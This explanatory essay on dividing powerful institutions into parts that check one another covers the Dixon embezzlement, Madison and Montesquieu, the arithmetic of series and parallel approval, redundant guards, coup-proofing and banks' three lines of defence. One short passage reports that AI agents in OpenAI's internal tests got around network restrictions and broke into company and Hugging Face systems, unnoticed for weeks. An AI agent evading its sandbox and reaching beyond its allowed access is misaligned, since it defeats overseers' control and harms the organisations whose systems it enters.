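# Dividing a powerful institution into parts that check one another, and what to ask when the parts share people

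## The problem of overseeing a powerful institution, and three structural answers

Oversight of a powerful institution means that someone other than the people who run it can find out what they are doing and, if necessary, stop it or change it. The institution might be a national government, a bank, a city treasury or a company that develops advanced AI. The simplest arrangement is a single overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a standing committee. But the people under oversight can win the overseer over, feed it false information or ignore its findings, and someone then has to oversee the overseer. Designers have three structural answers. They can divide the institution into parts that check one another, decide which people may serve in more than one part, and rely on outside bodies that the institution does not control, such as courts, rivals, unions or the press, to check it.

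### An everyday case

The first tool is most familiar from bookkeeping. In a carefully run firm, one person approves a payment, another records it and often a third holds the money, so a thief needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets this rule for the whole federal government in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which took effect with fiscal year 2026. GAO tells managers to consider separating the authority to approve an operation, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. Where an office has too few people for that, managers must design another control.

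Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people, had no such separation. Rita Crundwell became both its comptroller and its treasurer in 1983. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that she alone controlled, and over two decades she stole $53.7 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois (*Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*). She collected the city's mail so that nobody else would see the statements, and she told budget meetings that money was short because the state was behind in its payments. She made 159 fake state invoices for the auditors. On average she took more than $2.5 million a year. CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting firm settles $35M lawsuit* (2013) put the city's operating budget at about $10 million.

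So Dixon did have an overseer, an outside accounting firm now called CliftonLarsonAllen, but Crundwell kept true information from it. The firm was also badly placed to notice the fraud. CPA Practice Advisor reported that it did the city's monthly bookkeeping and payroll as well as the audit, so it was partly judging its own work. *Fraud in Dixon Illinois*, a teaching case from Auburn University (Sawayda, 2015), adds that the firm was Crundwell's personal accountant and that she had played on its softball team in the 1980s. After a 2005 rule barred auditors from combining the two kinds of service, the firm gave up the audit. The city's lawsuit alleged that it kept doing the audit work and had an accountant from a nearby town sign the results; the firm maintains that it only compiled basic financial information for him. It paid $35.15 million of the $40 million settlement.

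The fraud came out in 2011, while Crundwell was on a long unpaid leave and Kathe Swanson, a city clerk, was doing her job. Swanson asked the bank for the statements of all the city's accounts, found one she had never heard of and took it to the mayor, who went to the authorities. Having someone else do the job for a while was enough to expose the fraud, without any reorganisation. The next finance director did reorganise the work, so that no one, herself included, could complete an entire process alone.

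All three tools apply to this case. Splitting the comptroller's job from the treasurer's would have divided the institution. Keeping the auditor away from the payroll is a rule about who may serve in two parts. The FBI, the civil courts and the bank were outside bodies. The bank failed too, because it let one person open the account without the formal resolution it required.

A *part* is a unit of an institution with its own task, people and powers. In this case, a separate treasurer's office would have been a part. A *check* is a power of one part to block, delay, correct or expose what another part does. A clerk who may ask the bank for every statement has a check, even though she cannot stop a payment. A *veto* is a check that stops an action, such as the power to withhold a required second signature. *Collusion* is a deal between parts that are supposed to check each other, at the expense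 of those they serve. GAO uses the word for two or more employees acting together to commit fraud, waste or abuse, and says this is why separating duties can reduce but not eliminate the risk of managers overriding controls.

### How a lone overseer fails

An overseer may have all the information it needs and still come to serve the interests of those it oversees, a problem called *capture*. In a classic example, an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that established the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the courts had narrowed the commission's functions so far that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", while its existence satisfied the public demand for supervision. He added that the older such a commission became,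 the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the famous letter is one interested observer's prediction, with no direct evidence that the commission went on to behave that way. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, often because staff move between an agency and its industry, which makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. Under their stricter definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, regulation is captured only if the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly turn it away from the public interest and toward the industry's. An agency that is merely slow, underfunded or mistaken does not qualify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and that there are no agreed measurements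 or warning signs of capture. That uncertainty is a reason not to rely on one regulator, since the public may condemn a sound one or fail to notice when it has stopped doing its job.

Other overseers do their job but change nothing. Pennsylvania's constitution created a Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to inquire whether the legislature and the executive had kept within their powers. It found that the legislature had committed serious violations, including passing many bills without first printing them for the public, infringing the right to trial by jury and altering judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. James Madison, a leading framer of the US Constitution and later president, discussed the council in *The Federalist 50* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed this essay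 and no. 51, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Madison knew of no case in which the council's rulings on constitutional questions had altered practice, and in one instance the sitting legislature seems to have rejected its reading and won. He also doubted that periodic review could restrain an assembly intent on some aim, because the prospect of censure in ten or twenty years would not deter it, and by then the damage would often be complete.

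Adding a second overseer above the first only moves the problem up a level. Plato had one of his speakers call it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, and some five centuries later the Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz (2007), an economist who studied how to design rules for self-interested people, described the regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Second-level guards need third-level guards, and so on without end, but the supply of guards is finite. Letting each guard watch several others does not help for long, because their capacity is limited.

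Hurwicz's "true game" includes illegal moves as well as legal ones, though people who write rules tend to consider only the legal ones. The rules hold only if breaking them is less attractive than keeping them. He added that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats, so a corrupt office may not contain even one reliable guard.

Hurwicz was still fairly optimistic on the basis of what he called "casual empiricism", since many rules do hold. Some need no guard, such as a car park rule enforced by devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Others hold because a few officials, whom he called "intervenors", have the standards and the standing to discourage misconduct by those below them. He thought elective office helps even without such people. But finding intervenors depends on luck and careful selection, and he conceded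 that they may be rare. The structural alternative is to have two parts of the institution watch each other, so that there is no last guard whom nobody watches. That works only if each part has both the power and a reason to resist the other.

### Montesquieu and Madison

The loop entered constitutional thinking chiefly through the French philosopher Montesquieu. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu (1748) observed that everyone with power tends to push it as far as it will go, and concluded that "power should be a check to power". He distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge. If one person or body both makes the laws and carries them out, it can enact tyrannical laws and then apply them tyrannically.

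He also distinguished the power of *resolving*, the right to make a decision or amend one, from the power of *rejecting*, the right to annul someone else's decision. He wanted the executive to be able to reject legislation but never to make it. Without a veto, he argued, the executive would soon lose its powers to the legislature, and with a right to make laws as well, it would end liberty. He refused the legislature a matching veto over the executive because executive business usually needs quick action, and he blamed Rome's tribunes, who could halt executive action as well as legislation, for "infinite mischief". He recognized the drawback that powers arranged this way would naturally settle into "repose or inaction" and move together only because events force them to.

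Forty years later opponents of the proposed US Constitution quoted Montesquieu against it, complaining that it mixed the three powers. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but he thought the opponents had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu's model was England, where the king could reject any law and appointed the judges, and one house of the legislature was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected to the same hands exercising the *whole* power of two departments, but not to one department having a partial role in another's work, or some control over it. Madison also examined eleven state constitutions and found that none kept the departments entirely apart. Maryland's declared that the powers ought to be "forever separate and distinct", yet its legislature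 chose the head of the executive.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison made the stronger claim that some mixing is necessary. He argued that separation will not last unless the departments are connected closely enough for each to have a constitutional control over the others. Written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", had already failed. Virginia's constitution required the departments to be separate and barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one at a time. Yet Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature decided disputes that belonged in court and habitually directed the executive. Judges and executive officers could not object effectively because they depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their posts.

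Virginia and Pennsylvania are only two cases, and Madison chose them while campaigning for ratification. He conceded that the war might have contributed to some of Pennsylvania's violations. But the problem in Virginia could arise in any period, because people seldom resist those who set their pay.

His remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788) is to make each department independent, with its members having as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and as little control as possible over their pay. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Each department also needs "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others, both of which Virginia's governor lacked. The means are powers such as the veto. The motive comes from tying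 officeholders' own interests to the rights of their office, so that ambition counteracts ambition.

Madison did not expect this to make the departments equal. He thought the legislature dominates in a republic, so he would split it into two houses and strengthen the executive. He did not trust an absolute veto to be enough on its own, because the executive might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary times.

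He also thought the principle applied throughout human affairs, "private as well as public". He saw it especially in the lesser offices, where the usual aim is to arrange the posts so that each checks the other. This is the bookkeeper's rule that Dixon lacked. The same essay describes an early form of the third tool, in which the states and the federal government would control each other and each would also be divided internally.

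The weak point is motive, because Madison required that officeholders want to defend their department but did not show that they would put it before their party or their friends. His own description of the Council of Censors gives a reason for doubt, since the same names stood on opposite sides of every question, however minor or unrelated to the others.

### Dividing functions and dividing people

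Madison's argument involves both whether the design gives different functions to different parts and whether different people fill those parts. These questions are easy to confuse, but a design can satisfy either condition without the other.

Montesquieu described a Venice in which one council legislated, a second body held the executive power and a third judged. But all the magistrates came from the same hereditary nobility, which made the three "almost one and the same power". He granted that the tribunals did temper one another and that the nobles did not always want the same thing. Dixon's audit had the same flaw on a small scale, because one firm did both the auditing and the bookkeeping.

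By contrast, Virginia's legislature had many members but ended up holding all three functions of government. Jefferson wrote, in a passage Madison quoted, that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". Having more people can even make matters worse. Madison suspected that Pennsylvania's large executive council took more unauthorised measures than a single executive would have, because no member answered individually for what the group did.

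The US Constitution deliberately mixes functions, for instance by giving the president a veto over bills, but it keeps the people separate by barring members of Congress from holding another federal office at the same time. Montesquieu would have approved of keeping the people separate, because he thought liberty would end if a group chosen from the legislature held the executive power. The same persons, he wrote, "would be always able to possess, a share in both". His claim was too strong, since modern parliamentary democracies, including Britain, draw their ministers from the legislature and remain free, though they rely on independent courts and elections to compensate.

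Different people may also be less independent than a list of names implies. The Council of Censors was a separate body with a separate task, but its leading members had held office in the years under review. Two had been vice presidents of the state, fourteen had sat in the assembly, and some had supported or opposed the measures they were now judging. Madison thought that barring such people would fail, because the job would go to less able men who belonged to the same parties and owed their election to them. Any rule that excludes insiders loses some ability, but whether their replacements are more independent depends on how far the ties reach. In Pennsylvania party ran through the whole political class, so new members would have been divided in the same way. In Dixon the ties were a payroll contract, some friendships and one woman's control of the mail, and a clerk with a full set of bank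 statements was able to uncover the fraud.

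## Ways to divide an institution, and what each added check catches and costs

Where designers split an institution determines which abuses become harder. A common split separates proposing an action from approving it. Before a rocket launch, the launch team polls every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who controls AI companies, uses this poll as its example of real authority to stop something, because a station can stop the launch without first winning an argument. An approver can prevent harm, which matters most when the action is irreversible, but good proposals have to wait for approval too.

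Another option is to let one part act and have another check the work afterwards. This avoids holding up the work, but harm can occur before the check. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a delay of this kind at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

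The bookkeeper's rule of separating custody of assets from the records of them matters for investment firms too. Bernard Madoff's New York firm both held its clients' money and wrote their account statements. When it collapsed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. An independent custodian would have had its own figures, which someone could have compared with the statements.

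An institution can also have one body make rules and another judge cases under them. A body that does both can stretch a rule to fit somebody it wants to punish. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes rules for financial markets, and for years it also tried many fraud cases before judges on its own staff. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury, which the SEC's in-house tribunals could not offer. The majority relied on the constitutional right to a jury trial, not on a general rule against combining the two jobs.

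Designers can also give two units the same job and let them compete. Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi had a paramilitary police unit alongside the regular armed forces, and it helped defeat an air force coup attempt in 1982. This costs more than the other ways to divide an institution because it means paying for everything twice, and the rivals may fight each other.

### What a second or third approval does to the error rate

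Every approver makes mistakes, so adding one changes which mistakes the institution makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows how by comparing two ways of arranging the same pair of fallible checkers. In a "hierarchy" the checkers work in series, so a project goes ahead only if the lower bureau approves it and then the higher bureau does too. In a "polyarchy" they work in parallel, as two competing firms do, so a project that one firm rejects can still go ahead if the other accepts it.

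If each checker passes a given project with probability p, the project survives the series arrangement with probability p² and the parallel arrangement with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1. So the parallel arrangement lets through more projects, both good and bad. Sah and Stiglitz concluded that series approval rejects more good projects and parallel approval accepts more bad ones, however one defines good and bad.

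Suppose each checker passes 20% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones, and that checkers judge independently. The table shows what happens to 100 good and 100 bad proposals. The last column is the number of good proposals passed minus the number of bad ones passed, which is the net benefit if a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good.

| Who must approve | Bad proposals passed | Good proposals passed | Net benefit |
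|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Both of two (series) | 4 | 81 | 77 |
| All of three (series) | 0.8 | 72.9 | 72.1 |
| Either of two (parallel) | 36 | 99 | 63 |
| Any of three (parallel) | 48.8 | 99.9 | 51.1 |
| A majority of three | 10.4 | 97.2 | 86.8 |

The second veto seems worthwhile, since it blocks 16 more bad proposals and loses nine good ones. The third blocks only 3.2 more bad ones and loses 8.1 good ones, so it is worth adding only if a bad proposal does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a good one does good. For a fourth veto, that ratio must be above 11. Long approval chains therefore make sense for handling nuclear weapons but very little sense for buying stationery. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that nuclear weapons guards in Russia follow a three-man rule, where a two-man rule is more usual.

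The better arrangement also depends on the share of proposals that are good. With two checkers this accurate, series approval beats parallel approval unless more than 64% of the proposals are good. Sah and Stiglitz explain that the two arrangements give different results only when the checkers disagree, so the choice depends on whether the proposals they disagree on are worth having on average. In the example above, the checkers disagree on 18 good proposals and 32 bad ones, so it is better to reject all 50.

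A majority vote among three checkers does better than a single checker in both columns, because the other two can outvote one person's mistake. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analysed committees alongside the two pure forms and weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient. But a majority rule lets two people overrule a justified objection. With the numbers above, it beats unanimity among three only if a bad proposal does less than about 2.5 times as much harm as a good one does good, so the single veto is still the better rule for catastrophic decisions.

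The number of people who must agree matters more than whether their power is called approval or veto. Sah and Stiglitz show that letting a project proceed unless both checkers veto it gives the same results as parallel approval, where either checker can approve it. Likewise, if anyone may stop an activity, it continues only while everyone approves, as in series approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord on a Toyota assembly line that any worker may pull to halt the whole factory without being punished. The rocket poll works the same way.

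Requiring every approver to agree can cause harm when doing nothing is also dangerous. If ten independent approvers each pass 90% of good proposals, only about 35% of those proposals will get past all ten. When a proposal fails, the institution keeps whatever it already had, however bad. For example, US federal spending needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president (or enough votes to override him), and when they could not agree in autumn 2025, much of the government closed for 43 days. Most countries avoid such shutdowns by letting the previous budget continue, so a veto can still block a new budget without closing the government.

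So far, checkers have had the same standards in either arrangement. In the second half of their article, Sah and Stiglitz let checkers choose their standards. A bureau sets a lower bar when it knows another bureau will recheck its decisions. A firm in the parallel arrangement sets a higher bar, because nobody will recheck its acceptances and some of the projects it sees are its rival's rejects. When checkers adjust their standards, the series arrangement doesn't necessarily block more bad projects. In one example that Sah and Stiglitz solved in full, parallel approval did better when fewer than half of the projects were good, the reverse of their result with fixed standards.

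In their model, the lower bar is a sensible choice, not laziness. The two bureaus choose standards that maximise their joint profit, and if each is a little lenient, they keep good projects that two strict checkers would have rejected. Trouble starts when a checker relaxes further than that because checking is tiresome and someone else will also do it.

### Checks that fail together

All the figures in the table depend on the checkers judging independently. Suppose that with probability c the second checker's verdict simply matches the first's, and that otherwise the two judge independently. If each passes a bad proposal with probability q, then both pass it with probability

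c·q + (1 − c)·q²

With q = 0.2 and c = 0.3, this comes to 0.06 + 0.028, or 8.8%, more than double the 4% that independent checkers would let through. The increase comes from *common-cause failure*, in which several checks fail together because they share a person, a source of information, an assumption or a pressure. If c is 1, the institution pays for a second checker who adds no protection.

If a third checker shares the same common cause, 6.6% of bad proposals still pass, and adding more checkers cannot bring the figure below c·q, here 6%. Reducing c to 0.1 with only two checkers lowers the figure to 5.6%. So an institution with somewhat correlated checkers will often gain more from making two of them independent than from hiring a third.

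A shared person raises c. Someone who serves in both parts brings the same beliefs, loyalties and blind spots to both decisions, and if that person effectively decides for both, c is 1. A shared person may also bring information that lowers q, which counteracts the rise in c. With c at 0.3, the information would have to cut each checker's rate of passing bad proposals from 20% to about 11% to match two separate, less informed checkers, who together would pass 4%. An improvement that large is possible but hard to achieve.

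A shared source can do as much damage as a shared person. Dixon's auditors saw invoices that Crundwell had forged, and a second audit firm would probably have passed the same invoices. Nobody has good measurements of c for most institutions. An organisation could estimate it by planting known errors and recording how often two reviewers miss the same ones, beyond chance, but few try.

An older argument, over whether duplication is waste, raises the same question about independence. The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in 1969 in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He had been on an airliner that landed safely after going through emergency routines, and the pilot told him afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder but other features of the aircraft had compensated. Landau argued that an airliner is reliable and adaptable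 because it is so redundant. Administrators who remove every overlap act as if they already know the right way to do the job. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes a passage in which he wrote that error could not be detected in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, made the opposing case after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US authorities rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) the central point is that guards, unlike spare parts, know about one another. He described three ways in which adding guards can backfire:

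- An extra guard may be a traitor who disables the rest, which Sagan called a common-mode error.
- Each guard may do less because the others are there, which he called social shirking.
- Managers who feel better protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

In northern Iraq in 1994, two US fighter pilots relied on each other when they were supposed to confirm independently what they were looking at before they fired. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, recounts that the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, so the two checks amounted to hardly one. They shot down two US Army helicopters and killed all 26 people on board.

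The harm from shirking depends on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness, and Sagan's figures for this were only illustrations. In the one that Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, criticized, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, two guards are 84% effective, four are 76% and six are useless. Bunn showed that if each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there. All three assumptions are consistent with guards shirking when they have company, but they imply very different numbers of guards to hire.

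Bunn granted the general point, adding that interviews with guards suggested some US plants had worked their existing guards to exhaustion after 2001 and hired new ones in a hurry. But he gave reasons why more guards might help. Guards who expect to lose a gunfight may run away, and some told interviewers that they would. A larger force can also have two people present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Against three attackers, a single traitor would be a disaster among five defenders but should make little difference among 20. No public data showed how strong these effects were. Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that US facilities already stage, but noted that guards who know they are being tested probably shirk less than usual.

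*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error could make the system worse, and shirking increased the damage, but overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. A simulation can only work out the consequences of its assumptions, so Bunn's question about size remains open. The disagreement with Landau is narrower than it looks, because the airliner's backup systems did not share the rudder's fault, and the rudder's presence could not make them less reliable. Human checks give the same protection to the extent that they have those two properties, though the checkers must also be willing to check.

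### Rival armed forces

Rivalry looks like a way around the shirking problem, because each unit has its own reasons to watch the other. The best evidence comes from what political scientists call counterbalancing, in which rulers build a second armed force outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militia or a secret police, so that no single force can overthrow them.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing with data on many countries over time and 16 case studies, and expanded the work into a book in 2020. For the book she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. Many earlier studies looked at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, so it was hard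 to tell whether counterbalancing was the reason. De Bruin included cases where counterbalancing failed, as she explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021). Of the 16 coup attempts she examined closely, 12 failed and 4 succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

She found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed. This is a considerable benefit, since nearly half of all attempts succeed. Plotters in a divided military find it harder to coordinate because commanders of separate forces seldom meet. But the case studies suggested that a more important factor was fear within the second force. Its members expected the new rulers to disband or demote them, so some of them resisted.

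Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, however. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because the regular military resented it. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation from her data, that rulers create new forces because they already sense a coup coming. The type of force seemed to matter: new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, but she found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her four detailed comparisons fit this only in part. Sierra Leone and Cuba, whose rulers survived, had built paramilitary police. In Mali a militia provoked the army, but in Ghana a presidential guard did.

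The third result is that coups seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes it more likely that they will. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another attempt in 1965 grew into a civil war. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) estimated that about 25% of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, and argued that the danger is greatest when several independent forces are close to the centre of power.

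Other researchers have not overturned De Bruin's findings. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing the book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He took his research to be consistent with De Bruin's but wanted to know whether the result on coup success would hold up under other measures. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, used data on coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they succeed more often when plotters capture the leader, and that capture appears less likely where a presidential guard already exists. This physical protection would work even if the guard had no quarrel with the army.

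Few institutions have armed units, so the results on civil war do not transfer directly. The result on timing probably does, at least in part. A new rival threatens the established unit as soon as it is announced, but it takes longer to become strong enough to serve as a check. In De Bruin's data, the extra danger comes in the first year. A company that creates a second safety team to compete with the first should expect some of the same resentment, in the form of withheld information and fights over budget.

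Duplication can fail even without fighting between rival units if they have their own views about policy. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political principal who decides how many agencies should work on a task when the agencies may not share her aims. Redundancy helps her when no agency shares them. If one agency roughly does, adding others helps less, and several agencies may even do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others, which is the shirking Sagan described, but among whole agencies.

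### Three lines of defence

Banks have the most widely copied scheme of internal division, the "three lines of defence". The first line is the managers who take risks, for instance by making loans or trading, and who are responsible for controlling those risks. The second is the central risk and compliance teams, who monitor the managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines are working. Reputability (2013), a blog on reputational risk, pointed out that the scheme has another layer, because non-executive directors oversee all three lines through the audit or risk committee. It added that Britain's financial regulator had implicitly endorsed the model in 2003, and that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, still described it as sound governance in 2013.

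The three lines of defence did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after it emerged that banks had been manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The Commission's final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), put the peak cash cost of bailing out British banks at £133 billion. The Commission likened the banks' internal controls to Potemkin villages, with the appearance of oversight and none of the reality. It said the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", as quoted by Reputability, and thought they blurred responsibility and diluted accountability.

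Some of its findings explain why three lines gave so little protection. Executives with the best view of the risks were sometimes cut off from the board or lacked the status to speak up. Non-executive directors lacked the capacity or the incentive to challenge management. Unlike the vetoes in the table above, the second line mostly monitored and reported, and the third reviewed decisions afterwards, so a warning from either achieved nothing unless somebody with power acted on it. Multiplying the lines' error rates together would therefore greatly overstate the bank's safety.

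Having many people involved also made it hard to hold any of them responsible. Senior bankers pleaded ignorance or, when they couldn't, said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission's findings, quoted in a House of Lords debate that Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013) reproduces, called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects committed the murder together. Regulators could rarely get past it to punish anyone. This problem can occur without gridlock. Gridlock prevents action because too many people can block it, whereas these banks did a great deal and nobody had to answer for approving it.

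The criticism revived an old position in public administration. Herman Finer argued in the early 1940s that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a study of whether overlapping overseers overload the people who answer to them, treats this as the conventional view. Landau would reply that a single line of command is also a single point of failure. The Commission's plan accommodated both views. It kept the layers but wanted banks to assign every key responsibility to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. If a bank failed in some way, that person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The heads of risk, compliance and internal audit would get direct access to the board and more protection for their independence.

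The UK Government accepted much of this, including a new conduct regime for bank staff and a criminal offence of reckless misconduct for senior staff. Since March 2016 British banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for what. But the government dropped the reversed burden of proof, so regulators have to prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

The model survived, and *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, shows firms still using and debating it a decade later. Its defenders blame poor execution. In published evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, one witness called three lines of defence industry best practice and regretted that the government had not adopted it for national risks. But the witness also asked for an overseer outside the department concerned, with real powers, and for independent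 experts, accountable to Parliament, to scrutinise both. Banks before 2008 had the three layers without much of that power or independence. There is little direct evidence on either side. Banks in many countries adopted the model without anyone testing whether it reduces losses, and a test would be hard now because so few large banks do without it.

Naming the person responsible for a decision can make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person on every consequential decision at AI companies, so that a committee cannot obscure who is responsible, but they warn against judging that person only by results. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager who fears blame can similarly refuse anything difficult, which brings back gridlock. They propose reviewing whether the decision maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty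 and replied in writing to warnings. A manager could then defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

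## Why one part would resist another instead of making a deal with it

The arithmetic of second and third approvals holds only if the checkers are willing to object. Madison did not take that willingness for granted, so he wanted officeholders to have both the means to resist and a motive for doing so. The means depend not only on a formal power to refuse but also on who appoints the checkers, who pays them, who can dismiss them and what they can see. The motive is what they personally gain by objecting rather than staying silent. Even checkers with strong formal powers may gain more by making a deal.

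### Who chooses and pays the checker

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer. This was the case even though the scheme had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports risked losing it. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years running. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many reports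 probably did not rest on a full set of measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. The audit rule covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random draw put 233 of them into a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings at the same sampling points. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

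Under the old system, an audit report was 29 percentage points more likely than a recheck to show a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people. Plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall in emissions at 28%. For water pollution, where the effect was clearest, the reductions came only from the heaviest polluters, whom the regulator was most likely to punish. The auditors could expose a plant but not close it, and their honesty seems to have mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on their reports.

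The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and her colleagues found signs that the accuracy pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system got it in the same year, so that comparison was not randomised. The higher fee may also have mattered simply because it covered the cost of doing the job. Even in the new system, auditors lied more about the pollutants that carried the heaviest penalties. A later report, *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, says the regulator was changing its audit rules in response to the findings.

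Duflo and her colleagues cautioned that their results might not apply to other sectors, such as finance. But finance has a similar payment arrangement, since companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. By mid-2009, 80% of the complex mortgage-era securities that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade. Even honest ratings would have suffered in a housing crash, so a comparison within one agency is better evidence. Its internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades.

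### Loyalty to party

An auditor in Gujarat had little tie to a plant beyond the fee, but in a government the checkers and the checked often belong to the same party. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that party loyalty usually overrides loyalty to a branch.

Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress because their own importance rested on its powers. Levinson and Pildes thought that elections give members a different interest, because members win office on a party's programme and suffer when its reputation falls. A member of the president's party therefore usually gains when the president succeeds. A senator who defends the Senate's powers against a president of her own party faces angry voters and a primary challenger alone, while all hundred senators share the benefit, including her opponents. So when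 one party holds the presidency and both houses, the checks between them weaken greatly. When the parties divide control, the checks return, sometimes strongly enough to cause gridlock.

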